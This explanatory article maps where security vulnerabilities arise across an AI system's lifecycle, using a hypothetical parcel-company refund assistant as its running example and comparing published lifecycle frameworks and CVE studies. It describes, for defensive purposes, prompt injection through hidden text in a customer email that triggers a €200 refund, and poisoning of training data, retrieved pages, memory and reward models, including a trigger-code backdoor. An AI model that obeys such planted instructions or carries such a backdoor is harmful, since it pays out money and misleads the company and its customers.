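# Where vulnerabilities arise in the AI lifecycle, from business design to model response

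## What happens between the decision to build an AI system and the answer it gives?

The AI lifecycle is the series of stages an AI system passes through, from the decision to build it to its retirement. Software engineers have long described ordinary computer systems this way, mainly to plan work and divide responsibility. People who work on AI security also use the lifecycle to identify where someone could attack a system, or where it could fail without an attack. Published versions count the stages differently, but seven are enough to follow a system from a business decision to a single reply: business design, data, training and fine-tuning, testing and deployment, prompt engineering, the assembled prompt, and the response.

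A hypothetical parcel company wants an assistant on its website to take over some of its support staff's work. The assistant uses the company's help pages to answer customers' questions, reads the emails they send in, and can issue refunds of up to €200 without anyone's approval. It is built around a large language model, a program that continues a given text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Conventional software fetches the help pages, opens the mailbox and pays the refunds.

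### The seven steps

| Step | What it produces | Who controls it | When it happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business design | A decision on what the assistant is for, what it may read and what it may do | The parcel company | Once, with occasional revisions |
| Data | The texts from which the model learns | Mostly the model's maker | Before each round of training |
| Training and fine-tuning | The weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour | The model's maker, and the parcel company if it fine-tunes | Seldom |
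| Testing and deployment | Test results and a version in service | The maker for the model, the parcel company for the assistant | At each release |
| Prompt engineering | Standing instructions and a template | The parcel company | Before launch, then whenever someone edits the wording |
| The assembled prompt | The full text that the model receives for one request | No one party: company, customers and outside writers all contribute | At every request |
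| The response | A reply, or a request to take an action | The model generates it; the parcel company controls what its software does with it | At every request |

Business design consists of choices, such as the parcel company's decision that the assistant may pay refunds of up to €200 and open customers' emails. Microsoft's *Perform secure design review and threat modeling*, a guide for software designers, also starts at this stage. Designers first write down the system's business functions, who uses it, what data it holds, and the real-world consequences if it failed. They also list its assets, meaning anything in it worth protecting. For the assistant, these include customers' addresses, the refund money, and customers' trust.

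The model's maker gathers the training data, largely by copying more text from the public internet than anyone could read. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a reference work from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens of text to make the best use of the computing power that goes into training it. The model is never trained on the parcel company's help pages. Instead, when a customer asks a question, the software finds the relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

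Training turns the data into weights. Vassilev and colleagues illustrate the usual order with InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model that followed instructions. During pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token from a huge amount of raw internet text. The resulting base model continues any text fluently but does not reliably answer questions. Supervised fine-tuning then trains it further on a much smaller set of ideal answers. Next, people compare alternative answers, and a separate reward model learns from their choices to score answers much as they would. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the weights so that the model produces answers with high scores. The parcel company could add another round of fine-tuning, say on a few thousand old replies from its support staff, or it could use the model unchanged.

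The model's maker and the parcel company divide the work of testing and deployment. The maker tests the model in general, then either publishes the weights, so that others can copy and alter them, or keeps them on its own servers and sells access through an API, an interface that other programs send requests to. The parcel company runs narrower tests to check whether this model, with these help pages and this refund tool, handles questions about parcels correctly.

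In prompt engineering, the company writes and tests the instructions and the template that software uses to build each prompt. This work mainly produces the system prompt, which holds standing instructions that go before the customer's message, such as "be brief", "rely on the help pages" and "never promise a delivery date". The template adds slots for the customer's message and other material. The company writes a first version before launch, so in practice this step overlaps with testing. After launch, an employee can change the wording in minutes, and each edit changes the system that the testers approved.

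When a customer writes in, software fills the slots. The result, known as the context, may include the system prompt, the customer's message, earlier turns of the conversation, two passages from the help pages and an email from last week. Company staff wrote some of this, the customer wrote some, and the email may quote a third person the company has never dealt with. The model receives all of it as one run of text. Language models have no separate channels for data and instructions, and Vassilev and colleagues trace many security problems in applications built on these models to that fact.

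The response may be a message to the customer or a tool call, which is a structured request that the surrounding software carries out. A model that can act on other systems through tool calls is an agent. Suppose a customer reports that a vase worth €45 arrived broken. The model first produces a request to look up the parcel, and the software runs the search and adds the tracking record to the context. The model then produces a request to refund €45 based on this longer context. The software checks the amount against the limit, pays the refund, and adds the confirmation to the context. On the third pass, the model produces a reply to the customer. For one customer message, the software has assembled three prompts and the model has produced three responses, and the customer sees only the last response.

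### Who carries out which steps

Few companies do all of this themselves. The organisation that makes a model is its provider, and the one that puts it to use is the deployer. Vassilev and colleagues observe that with generative AI, which produces text or images, different organisations often handle data collection, training, deployment and application building. In their outline of how a business adopts a language model, the business defines its problem, chooses a model instead of collecting data and training one, then adapts the model and connects it to its own software.

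British surveys show a similar pattern. For its *AI Adoption Research Report*, the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology commissioned IFF Research and Technopolis Group to study how businesses use AI, partly through telephone interviews. Among businesses already using AI, 85% used language and text-generation tools, which the report attributes to the easy availability of off-the-shelf products. In-house development was not widespread, and only 7% used agents. Bharier, Etheridge and Morais (2026), in *AI Adoption and Workforce Change in SMEs*, drew on a British Chambers of Commerce survey of nearly 700 small and medium firms. Most users relied on widely available tools such as ChatGPT or Copilot, while around one firm in ten had a bespoke system.

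The surveys differ widely on how many firms use AI. The government's research found that 80% of businesses neither used it nor planned to, while the Chambers' survey found that over half used it. Neither figure is a reliable guide to the national total, but the surveys agree on how firms get their AI. The parcel company would probably count among the one in ten with a bespoke system, but it may not have trained any model itself. It controls the business design, the prompt engineering and the software around the model. What it knows about the training data depends largely on what the provider chooses to disclose.

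### Build time and run time

Build time is the weeks or months in which people plan, train and release a system. Run time is the seconds in which the system handles one request. The business design, data, training and testing stages belong to build time and happen once or rarely. The assembled prompt and the response exist only at run time, and a busy assistant produces them thousands of times a day. Prompt engineering spans both periods because people write the prompt template at build time and software fills it in at run time.

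In most products of this kind, the weights stay fixed while the system is in use. The assistant learns nothing from the customer with the broken vase, and what looks like memory in a later conversation is stored text that software has put back into the context. Some systems do learn during use. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, released on Twitter in 2016, updated itself in real time from its exchanges with users, and Microsoft took it down after less than 24 hours. Vassilev and colleagues list it as the first real-world case of poisoning, the corruption of a model through the data it learns from.

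The same paper treats the line between training and use as one of the major divisions among attacks. The line also matters for defence, because defenders have much less time to act once the system is in use. While the system is being built, an engineer can spend a week examining a dataset or postpone the release. During use, nobody reads most conversations as they happen, and a check usually has to be a program that finishes within the time a customer is willing to wait.

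### Vulnerability, threat, attack and risk

A vulnerability is a weakness in a system's design, data, model, software or operation that someone can exploit or an accident can trigger. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) defines the word similarly, as do many of the more than a dozen definitions in NIST's security glossary, though a few of those mention only deliberate exploitation. Vulnerabilities can arise as early as design and as late as deployment, according to CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that coordinates the handling of software flaws. If the parcel company's refund tool checks every payment against the €200 limit but keeps no count of payments already made, the missing count is a vulnerability whether or not anyone ever notices it.

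A threat is a harmful event that might happen, in this case a series of undeserved refunds. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang tie the term to a vulnerability that makes the event possible. Most definitions in NIST's *threat* entry are broader, covering any circumstance or event that could harm an organisation or individuals through an information system. By those definitions, fraud is a threat to every company that pays refunds by computer, whether or not its software has a vulnerability.

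An attack is deliberate but need not succeed. One definition in NIST's *attack* entry includes any attempt to gain unauthorised access or to compromise a system. A customer who reports the same broken vase ten times, hoping for ten refunds, is attacking the assistant. If another customer emails a complaint, hears nothing, repeats it in the chat window and receives two refunds, they have triggered the same weakness by accident.

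Risk combines how bad an event would be with how likely it is, and both factors recur throughout NIST's *risk* entry. If the assistant handled 10,000 conversations a day and wrongly refunded €200 in one of every thousand, the company would lose €2,000 a day, even though no single refund exceeded the limit.

NIST's *attack surface* entry defines the term as the set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to "enter, cause an effect on, or extract data from" it. The assistant's attack surface includes its chat window and mailbox, where text comes in, and its replies, through which information can leave. The extent of the surface depends on where one draws the system's boundary. If the system includes the model's history, the websites from which the provider collected training data are also part of the surface.

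A trust boundary is a point where data or control passes from a less trusted party to a more trusted one. Microsoft's first example is the boundary between the public internet and a private network. The receiving side often needs to verify who is making a call and whether they have permission, and it may have to check or block the incoming data. A customer's email crosses a trust boundary when software places it in the model's context. A refund request crosses another when it passes from the model to the payment software, because the email may have influenced the request. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang consider the whole application as well as the weights because the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot and dangerous in an agent that can write to a database. Without the refund tool, a misleading email could lead to a misleading reply but not to a payment.

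### Security and safety

Security specialists usually describe what they protect as confidentiality, integrity and availability. Confidentiality means that only people entitled to information receive it, and the assistant breaches it by giving one customer another's home address. Integrity means that data and behaviour stay correct and free of tampering. It fails if an outsider alters a help page and the assistant then quotes a false compensation rule. Availability means that the service works when people need it. A flood of very long messages could keep real customers waiting or, where the provider charges by the amount of text, run up such a large bill that the company switches the assistant off. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang list the latter as a "denial-of-wallet" attack. Vassilev and colleagues use "privacy" instead of "confidentiality", and for generative AI they add misuse, in which someone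 gets round the owner's restrictions on the system's output.

Security means protecting the system from attackers, while safety means preventing the system from causing harm, whether or not an attacker is involved. If the assistant tells a customer that a damaged lithium battery can go in an ordinary parcel, and the parcel catches fire in a van, safety has failed even if nobody attacked the system. If a competitor planted the false advice in a help page, security has failed too.

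Vassilev and colleagues cover only attacks, leaving out design flaws that cause failures such as inaccuracy in normal use. One reason to study attacks separately is that an attacker searches for the rare input that makes a system fail and then repeats it, so an error rate from ordinary traffic is a poor guide to security. Maps of the lifecycle still usually show both attacks and accidental failures, because they are meant to locate weaknesses, and the same weakness can often lead to either. NIST's entry for *threat source* includes situations that may accidentally trigger a vulnerability. The refund tool that keeps no count would pay both a fraudster and an impatient customer who asked twice about the same parcel. A record of earlier refunds for each parcel would stop both payments.

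## How do published maps divide the lifecycle?

The seven steps used for the parcel company are one of many ways to divide an AI system's lifecycle. Published maps have from two to 32 stages. They differ on where the lifecycle begins, whether it includes retirement, and where retrieval belongs. This is partly because project managers need maps for scheduling work, while security researchers need them for classifying attacks.

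### From software projects to machine learning

Engineers were dividing large software projects into stages decades before machine learning was common. Textbooks later called this sequence the systems development life cycle. It runs from establishing what a system must do, through design, programming and testing, to operation and maintenance. Winston Royce, an American software engineer, drew the best-known version in a 1970 paper on managing large software projects. He warned against following it in one direction only. Testing comes near the end, so a team may not discover a basic design fault until it has spent most of its money.

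Data mining, the search for useful patterns in large stores of data, fitted this scheme poorly because nobody knows at the start what the data will support. In 2000 a consortium that included DaimlerChrysler and the software firm SPSS published CRISP-DM, the Cross-Industry Standard Process for Data Mining. Its six phases are business understanding, data understanding, data preparation, modelling, evaluation and deployment. In the first phase, the team decides what the business wants and turns it into a question that data could answer. The parcel company might start from the cost of late deliveries and end up asking which parcels will arrive late. During evaluation, the team checks whether the predictions are accurate and whether the answer helps the business. If the results are disappointing, the team may return to the first phase.

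CRISP-DM ends at deployment. In 2021 Stefan Studer and colleagues proposed a successor for machine learning, CRISP-ML(Q), where the Q stands for quality assurance. They added a last phase for monitoring and maintenance, because a model can become less accurate as the world changes. They also merged business understanding with data understanding, since the available data often determines which goals are realistic. For each task, the team building the model identifies what could go wrong and chooses a check. This is close to mapping vulnerabilities, although the risks are mostly those of building a poor model, and attacks get less attention.

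### Maps from governments and standards bodies

International bodies also start the lifecycle with planning, as project managers do. The OECD, a policy organisation of mostly wealthy countries, lists seven phases in the 2024 revision of its recommendation on AI: plan and design, collect and process data, build or adapt a model, test, deploy, operate and monitor, and retire. The 2019 version had four phases, and the first covered everything up to a finished model. NIST adapted an OECD scheme for its 2023 AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organisations, and listed who typically does the work at each stage.

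ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 international standard for AI terminology, divides the lifecycle into eight stages, from inception to retirement. Two of them, continuous validation and re-evaluation, account for the possibility that a system stops serving its purpose even if nobody has altered it. ISO/IEC 5338, from 2023, lists processes instead of stages. A process such as data engineering may span several stages, so the standard has no stage count to compare with other maps.

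Cybersecurity agencies divide the same sequence into fewer, broader areas. *Guidelines for Secure AI System Development*, which Britain's NCSC and America's CISA published with partners in 16 other countries, has four: secure design, secure development, secure deployment, and secure operation and maintenance. The agencies wrote mainly for firms that, like the parcel company, build on a model someone else hosts. Design covers understanding the risks and weighing choices about the system and model. Development includes supply-chain security and operation includes handling updates, but the guidelines have no separate area for retirement.

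*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), from the European standards organisation ETSI, adds an end-of-life phase to those four. It assigns four of its 13 principles to design, five to development, one to deployment, two to maintenance and one to end of life. ETSI published the first version as a technical specification in April 2025 and adopted the current one as a European Standard that December. It gave national standards bodies until 30 September 2026 to withdraw any conflicting standards.

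As part of secure design, ETSI's standard requires a company deciding whether to create an AI system to document the business problem along with the security risks. ISO/IEC 22989 places that decision in its inception stage. But ETSI's mapping between the two standards assigns both secure design and secure development to ISO's design and development stage and matches nothing to inception, so it doesn't show that both standards cover the decision to build.

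*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, a guide from the American research organisation RAND, also has four stages: design, develop, deploy and operate. The names resemble those used by the NCSC and CISA, but "design" here covers protecting four inputs: algorithms, data, skilled people and computing power. Development covers the training process, deployment covers the finished weights, and operation covers the model's use inside products and organisations. A company that followed only this guide could protect its inputs thoroughly without considering whether the assistant should be able to pay refunds.

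RAND also marked the stages at which each of 15 families of security controls applies. Eleven, including access control, input checks and supply-chain security, apply at all four stages. The guide explains that the same safeguard takes a different form at each stage, and that a gap at one stage can undermine the whole system. Even so, stages seem to separate attacks better than they separate defences. Only a few families clearly depend on timing, such as run-time monitoring, which starts at deployment.

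### Maps from security researchers

NIST's reference work on attacks, by Vassilev and colleagues, uses the simplest division, between training a model and using it. Researchers who wanted finer maps have divided the lifecycle further in different ways.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) divides the lifecycle into seven stages, which are inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. The map is part of a criticism of current red teaming, the structured testing in which people or programs look for ways a system can fail or be misused. The paper argues that AI red teams mostly examine finished models, although failures can stem from decisions made before anyone writes code. It has no separate testing stage because it calls for critical review at every stage, starting with whether the problem needs AI at all. It gives retirement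 more attention than most maps do, covering old backups that still hold personal data and users who carry false assumptions about the old system over to its replacement.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang divide the lifecycle into eight stages: data collection, pretraining, post-training alignment, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting and inference, tool and agent execution, and deployment and maintenance. They treat these stages as security boundaries as well as steps in time, and the order is not strictly chronological. Deployment is listed last, but a system has to be deployed before it can retrieve a customer's email. In the broken vase example, the assistant would alternate between prompting and tool execution within a single conversation.

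*A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (Batzolis, Drosatos and colleagues, 2026) has the most detailed map, with 32 stages in four layers: six for data, nine for the model, five for distribution and 12 for the application. A new stage begins where the possible attackers, the things they could reach or their means of access change enough to need separate analysis. Batzolis and colleagues present 13 of the stages as new because earlier maps had not treated them separately. These include model signing, which lets a recipient verify that nobody has altered the weights, and the use of synthetic (model-generated) training data.

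In addition to the four layers, the map has 12 supporting activities, known collectively as LLMOps (the day-to-day operation of language models), and nine categories of governance, for a total of 53 units. Batzolis and colleagues acknowledge that this is a burden and suggest that organisations start with the four layers, add the 13 new stages next, and adopt the full scheme only when their security work is mature. They built the map by comparing earlier frameworks and research, and have not yet tested it against a set of incidents.

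| Map | Stages | First and last | What separates the stages | Without a stage of its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP-DM | 6 | Business understanding; deployment | Project tasks | Monitoring, retirement |
| CRISP-ML(Q) | 6 | Business and data understanding; monitoring and maintenance | Project tasks, with quality checks | Retirement |
| OECD (2024) | 7 | Plan and design; retire | Kinds of work | Prompting |
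| NIST AI Risk Management Framework | 6 | Plan and design; operate and monitor | Kinds of work and who does them | Prompting, retirement |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 8 | Inception; retirement | Changes in the system's status | Prompting |
| NCSC and CISA | 4 | Secure design; secure operation and maintenance | Development work | Data, prompting, retirement |
| ETSI | 5 | Secure design; secure end of life | Development work, then service life | Data, prompting |
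| RAND | 4 | Design; operate | What needs protection | Business decision, prompting, retirement |
| Vassilev and colleagues | 2 | Training; deployment | Whether the model is learning or in use | Business decision, retirement |
| Majumdar and colleagues | 7 | Inception; retirement | Where reviewers need new questions | Testing, prompting |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang | 8 | Data collection; deployment and maintenance | Where trust can fail | Business decision, testing, retirement |
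| Batzolis and colleagues | 32 | Data sourcing; decommissioning | Attackers, targets and means of access | Business decision |

The count of two for Vassilev and colleagues comes from Batzolis and colleagues, who compared their own map with 12 others. Only two of those 12, including ETSI's standard, include decommissioning. The comparison makes decommissioning look rarer than it is, because it leaves out the maps from the OECD, ISO/IEC 22989, and Majumdar and colleagues, which all include that stage.

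Maps with similar stage names can still place the same safeguard at different stages. Human oversight is a design principle in ETSI's standard, since engineers have to build in the means for a person to intervene. Batzolis and colleagues place it mainly in the application layer, where the person intervenes. Both placements are reasonable, but an auditor following ETSI's standard would interview the designers, while one following Batzolis and colleagues would visit the support desk.

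### Business decisions and prompts seldom share a map

In the table, none of the seven maps that begin with a business problem, a plan or an inception stage has a prompting stage. Only Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's map has a main stage named for prompting. It starts at data, but one map is weak evidence that maps with a prompting stage generally do. Many maps, including RAND's guide and the NCSC and CISA guidelines, have neither a separate stage for the business decision nor one for prompting.

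The maps differ partly because of their age. CRISP-DM appeared two decades before companies began writing instructions for language models. But age doesn't explain the difference between ETSI's standard and the paper by Majumdar and colleagues, which both date from 2025 and deal with generative AI. Their different purposes are a likelier explanation. People who plan and govern projects start from a decision and want stages that suit any kind of AI, including systems that predict late parcels and never receive a written prompt. Researchers who collect attacks on language models start from the places where attackers can get in. Prompts are an obvious entry point, while business plans seldom appear in attack reports.

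ETSI's standard gives prompts no lifecycle stage of their own, so a change to a prompt may not lead to new security tests. The standard treats prompts as assets to document, like datasets. Developers must keep an audit trail that covers the prompts built into a system, and they should log changes to system prompts. The standard also advises developers to repeat security testing after a major update, but it doesn't define "major". If an employee of the parcel company changes "never promise a refund" to "be generous with refunds", the log will contain the edit, but whether the company should test the assistant again depends on how it interprets "major".

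Batzolis and colleagues place writing and managing prompts under LLMOps, outside the main pipeline, as do all three academic descriptions of LLMOps they worked from. They put receiving prompts in the application layer, under inference (running the model) and input validation. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make a similar division. Their prompting stage deals mostly with hostile input at run time, while changes to prompt templates appear under maintenance.

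Strictly speaking, none of these maps treats prompt writing as a main stage. That is awkward for a deployer, which controls its prompts but usually not the model. The seven steps used for the parcel company combine features of two families of maps to include both business design and prompt engineering.

### What 529 recorded vulnerabilities show

Most of these maps rest on reading and argument. In *SoK*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead sorted 529 recorded software vulnerabilities by lifecycle stage. These records, called CVEs, come from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of known software flaws.

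The team searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for projects related to language models. It kept those with more than 1,000 stars (users' marks of approval), more than 30 reported issues and an update within the past year. After removing tutorials and other irrelevant results, it had 567 projects. It then gathered 4,157 vulnerability reports from public databases, security companies and huntr, a site that rewards people for finding flaws in AI software. After filtering these by date and relevance and removing duplicates, it had 597 reports.

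Two researchers independently labelled these by hand, and a third settled disagreements. On the first tenth of the sample, their agreement measured by Cohen's kappa was 0.65, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. They clarified the definitions and reached 0.91 on the next tenth. The final 529 records date from January 2023 to October 2024.

The original version of the paper has 13 stages and 75 projects. A revision, retitled *Demystifying LLM Supply Chain Vulnerabilities in the Wild*, has the same 529 records but 12 stages and 77 projects. The table below gives the revision's counts. The row for other model tools and the number of gateway projects come from subtracting the published figures from the totals.

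| Layer | Type of software | CVEs | Projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Retrieval (RAG) frameworks | 21 | 2 |
| Data | Data pipelines | 9 | 4 |
| Data | Vector databases, which find text by similarity of meaning | 8 | 3 |
| Model | Logging and LLMOps tools | 124 | 11 |
| Model | Training frameworks | 67 | 9 |
| Model | Quantization tools, which shrink models | 7 | 1 |
| Model | Inference systems | 7 | 1 |
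| Model | Other model tools | 21 | 9 |
| Application | Front ends and applications | 210 | 21 |
| Application | Agent frameworks | 41 | 12 |
| Application | Gateways, which give access to several models | 10 | 1 |
| Application | Plugins and tool calling | 4 | 3 |

Front ends account for two-fifths of the total, partly because the sample contains so many of them. Logging and LLMOps tools have slightly more per project, about 11 compared with 10 for front ends. Companies may keep their prompts in these tools. In one of them, Lunary, a flaw let a user from one organisation create, edit or delete prompts in another organisation's datasets. Another flaw let people who had been removed from an organisation keep changing its prompt templates with their old login tokens. If the parcel company had used a tool with that flaw, a dismissed employee could have rewritten the assistant's instructions on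 refunds without changing the model.

Wang and colleagues class 431 of the 529 flaws as traditional, meaning most web programmers would recognize them. These include 121 cases of path traversal, in which an attacker gets a program to open files outside the folder it should use. The other 98 flaws depend on features of language-model systems. In 28 of those, a program loads model files unsafely, so a malicious file can run code on the computer that opens it. Prompt injection, in which a model treats text from an untrusted source as an instruction, appears in 24, each time because software acted on the model's output without checking it. In one flaw in the widely used LangChain library, a manipulated prompt could make the model write database commands that stole or altered records.

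The low figure for the data layer is weak evidence of how dangerous training data is, because "stage" here means the type of software that contains the flaw, and poisoned text in a training set is not a software flaw. The figure also depends on which layer includes retrieval. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang treat retrieval as a separate stage, while Batzolis and colleagues put both retrieval and vector databases in the application layer. Moving those two rows to the application layer would reduce the data layer's count from 38 vulnerabilities to nine.

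The choice of sources also biases the counts. Of the 597 reports the team labelled, 397 came from huntr, so the results partly reflect which projects its users examined and which flaws they knew how to find. A web interface that anyone can install is an easier target than a training cluster inside a company. The 1,000-star threshold excludes obscure projects, and the search did not cover private code, which includes much of what large providers run. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that project names and descriptions may suggest the wrong stage, and that public records miss flaws nobody has reported.

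*Unveiling Large Language Model Supply Chain* (2025) traced dependencies among open-source packages, the reusable components from which programmers assemble software. It selected 13,486 packages related to language models from a set of 54,393 and found 180 distinct vulnerabilities that affected them directly. That is about a third as many as Wang and colleagues found in 77 projects, but the two totals count different things, and neither gives a rate for AI systems in general.

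The counts for agents are probably the most out of date. The records stop in October 2024, just before the release of the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools. Batzolis and colleagues make permission control for agents a separate stage, partly because of such protocols. The records include only four flaws in plugins and tool calling, because little of this software existed, or had been examined, at the time.

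### Which stages do the rules cover?

Batzolis and colleagues also placed three sets of rules on their map: NIST's voluntary risk framework, the EU AI Act, and ISO/IEC 42001, a management standard that companies can seek certification under. They assigned each provision to the stage where the activity it covers takes place and labeled it either decision-shaping or evidence-producing. Decision-shaping provisions govern a choice, such as which data to collect, while evidence-producing provisions call for something an outsider can inspect, such as a log or an incident report.

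The paper classifies 10 of the 11 provisions on the data and model layers as decision-shaping, and all 22 on later stages as evidence-producing. These counts exclude provisions that span the whole lifecycle, such as those on risk management and ethics. From this, the paper concludes that regulators see most at the end of the lifecycle, while the choices that matter most for security come early and are hard to reverse. A company could meet every later requirement without anyone outside it having verified its choice of data or alignment method.

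Responsibility shifts three times over the lifecycle. The data team passes records of the data's origin and bias checks to the team that trains the model, and no outsider confirms that the records are complete. The training team then supplies the documents for release. Finally, the provider hands over to the deployer, who becomes responsible for human oversight and for telling users that they are dealing with AI. The parcel company would be the deployer, accountable for how its assistant treats customers, but it would know little about the choices that shaped the model.

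The authors assigned the labels themselves. They call the mapping interpretive and expect the main pattern to hold if other analysts move some provisions. At least one label conflicts with the rest of the paper. The early provisions include two duties for providers of general-purpose models, which are models that others build on. These providers must publish a summary of the training data and test the model against attacks. Elsewhere, the paper describes the Act's duties for these providers as evidence-producing. If so, at most nine of the 11 early provisions can be decision-shaping.

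The result also depends on which rules one counts. ETSI's standard, which was not among the three, has nine of its 13 principles in design and development. Several of those require evidence early. Developers who train on public data, for example, must document where it came from and how they obtained it, because they may discover only after training that someone had poisoned it.

Batzolis and colleagues also make a stronger claim, that enforcement is "absent" from the data and model layers, which the text of the AI Act does not support. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the duties on providers of general-purpose models. Under Articles 91 to 93, it can demand documents, evaluate a model through an API or its source code, and ask a provider to reduce a serious risk or withdraw the model. Article 101 sets fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual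 turnover, whichever is higher. The paper cites the same two figures as evidence of heavy enforcement at the later layers.

A narrower version of the claim is still true. A provider does not need the Commission's approval for its training data or alignment method, and an evaluation may come long after training has finished. The Act's separate rules for high-risk systems include requirements on training data quality, but these do not yet apply. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. The delay also covers later-stage duties such as logging and human oversight, so for high-risk systems the contrast between early and late enforcement is mostly theoretical for now.

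The 32-stage map by Batzolis and colleagues begins with data sourcing, so it leaves out business design, the earlier stage in which a company chooses a system's purpose. The map therefore does not cover the choice behind the Act's highest fines, which reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover and apply to companies that sell or use AI for banned purposes, such as certain kinds of social scoring.

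## What does it mean to say that a vulnerability sits at a stage?

Suppose a customer emails the parcel company about a missing parcel and adds a line in white text telling the assistant to refund €200. The assistant treats the line as an instruction and requests the refund. An engineer might place this weakness at training, because the finished model cannot reliably tell instructions from other text. A support manager might place it at the assembled prompt, where the email reached the model. An auditor might choose business design, because the company could have decided then that a person must approve such refunds. All three would be right, because the engineer is describing where the weakness came from, the support manager where it did harm, and the auditor where the company could have stopped it.

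### Introduced, exposed and mitigated

Google's *SAIF Risk Map* (SAIF stands for Secure AI Framework) is an interactive guide to 15 risks, with a label for each of these places. A risk is "introduced" where a system, process or person could bring it in, "exposed" where security staff, software or users can recognise or encounter it, and "mitigated" where an organisation can reduce or remedy it. Google puts these labels on components, such as data storage or input-handling software, rather than on lifecycle stages. Some components are activities, such as training and evaluation, so their labels carry over easily to a lifecycle map. Others are harder to assign to a stage because, for example, a storage system may hold data from the first training run to the last conversation.

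Google's entry for prompt injection fits the refund email. Google calls the risk inherent in AI models because they can confuse instructions with input data. The risk is exposed during use, in the model and in the component that handles its input. To mitigate it, Google recommends filtering inputs and outputs, and training and evaluating the model to make it harder to fool. The provider can therefore train the model to ignore more planted instructions, while the parcel company can screen emails and check refund requests. If the map marked the risk only at training, it would give the company no reason to do either.

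"Exposed" can mean that someone has caught the problem or that it has reached users. The entry for data poisoning includes both, since exposure can happen while developers are filtering the data, or later, when the model gives malicious or inaccurate answers. A company drawing its own map would do better to mark the two separately, because developers who catch poisoned documents at the filter can delete them, but those who find them through the model's behaviour may have to train it again.

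For some risks, the weakness, the damage and the remedy are all in the same place. If an attacker tampers with a model in service, that place is the serving infrastructure. If an attacker steals the weights, storage systems are involved too. These are familiar server security problems, and their location causes little confusion.

The labels fall at different stages when a weakness comes from the way models work. Six of the 15 entries, including the one for prompt injection, attribute at least part of the risk to the model's nature. For these, nobody can go back to a particular stage and correct a mistake. The parcel company can still date its own exposure to prompt injection, which began when it decided to let a language model read strangers' emails, so its map could reasonably place "introduced" at business design. Google's entry for rogue actions, meaning unintended actions that a model's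 output sets off, similarly traces the risk to the point where developers connect agents or plugins to the system.

### When does a new stage begin?

Stage labels are useful only if they separate problems that need different treatment. Batzolis and colleagues therefore start a new stage when there is a meaningful change in who could attack, which artifacts (data, models or other files) they could reach, or how they could reach them.

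They divide attackers into four classes. External adversaries have no legitimate access and work indirectly, for example by planting text on websites that a provider will copy. Insiders, such as the people who label training data, can corrupt material as they create it. Supply-chain intermediaries control models or software on the way from developer to user. End users have valid accounts and attack through the same chat window as everyone else, so a firewall does little against them. The defences against end users are input checks, output filters and limits on what the system may do.

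The paper's worked example separates supervised fine-tuning from alignment, which here means training on human preferences, though many maps treat them as one stage. In fine-tuning, a dishonest data curator could add instruction-answer pairs that teach the model to grant a refund whenever a message contains a certain order code. In alignment, a dishonest evaluator could rank bad answers above good ones, and someone who trains the reward model could build a backdoor into it. Checking every instruction-answer pair would not reveal either alignment attack, because the corruption is in the rankings or the reward model.

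The example is convincing about artifacts but less so about the other two points. Batzolis and colleagues conclude that all three differ, yet they don't describe how the attackers' access differs, and curators and evaluators both appear to be insiders under the paper's own classification. The split still follows from the rule, since one important difference is enough. The paper uses similar reasoning to separate serving a model from running it. End users can attack both, but serving exposes configuration settings, while running the model exposes requests and answers.

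At the parcel company, the rule also separates prompt engineering from the assembled prompt, because changing the template requires an employee's login, whereas anyone with an email address can add text to the assembled prompt. The paper calls the rule a guiding heuristic, not a formal procedure. Analysts have to judge how large a difference must be to separate two stages, so two careful analysts could draw different maps.

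Using finer stages also doesn't guarantee that each attack will fit into just one. Batzolis and colleagues discuss attacks from 2024 that used the file format of models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share them. They assign these attacks to a range of five stages, from packaging to distribution. A weakness at run time can also affect later training. If a provider collects users' feedback to train its next model, an attacker can corrupt that model by submitting false feedback to the current one. This looks like a run-time problem on a map of the current model, even though it is a data problem for the next one.

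### Poisoning has several targets

The name of an attack often says too little about where it belongs. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use "poisoning" as their example, because an attacker can poison a model's pretraining data, the documents that a system retrieves, or the memory that an agent keeps between conversations. For the parcel company, these would be different problems:

| Target | Who could alter it | What it affects | How to remove it |
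|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining data | Someone whose web pages the provider copies | Potentially every product built on the model | The provider retrains or withdraws the model |
| Retrieved help pages | Someone who can add or edit a page | Conversations in which the software retrieves that page | The company corrects the page and updates the search index |
| The assistant's memory | A customer, through a chat or an email | Later conversations that load the false entry | The company deletes or isolates the entry |

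Of these, only poisoned pretraining data changes the weights. If the company responded to a poisoned help page by switching to another provider's model, the new model would receive the same false page. Cleaning the help pages, in turn, would not remove hidden behaviour learned from poisoned pretraining data. If a system fails to keep users' memories separate, one customer's false entry could also turn up in another customer's conversation.

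Attackers can also target preference data, tool descriptions, test benchmarks and monitoring logs. Poisoning a benchmark could mislead the people who decide whether the model is ready for release, even if the model's behavior doesn't change.

Hashemi Natanzi and Tang make the same point about privacy. Private data can leak from the weights, the context, stored documents or logs, and a defence for one location may not protect the others. A provider could prevent a model from memorising addresses in its training data, but the assistant would still reveal an address if the retrieval software fetched another customer's file.

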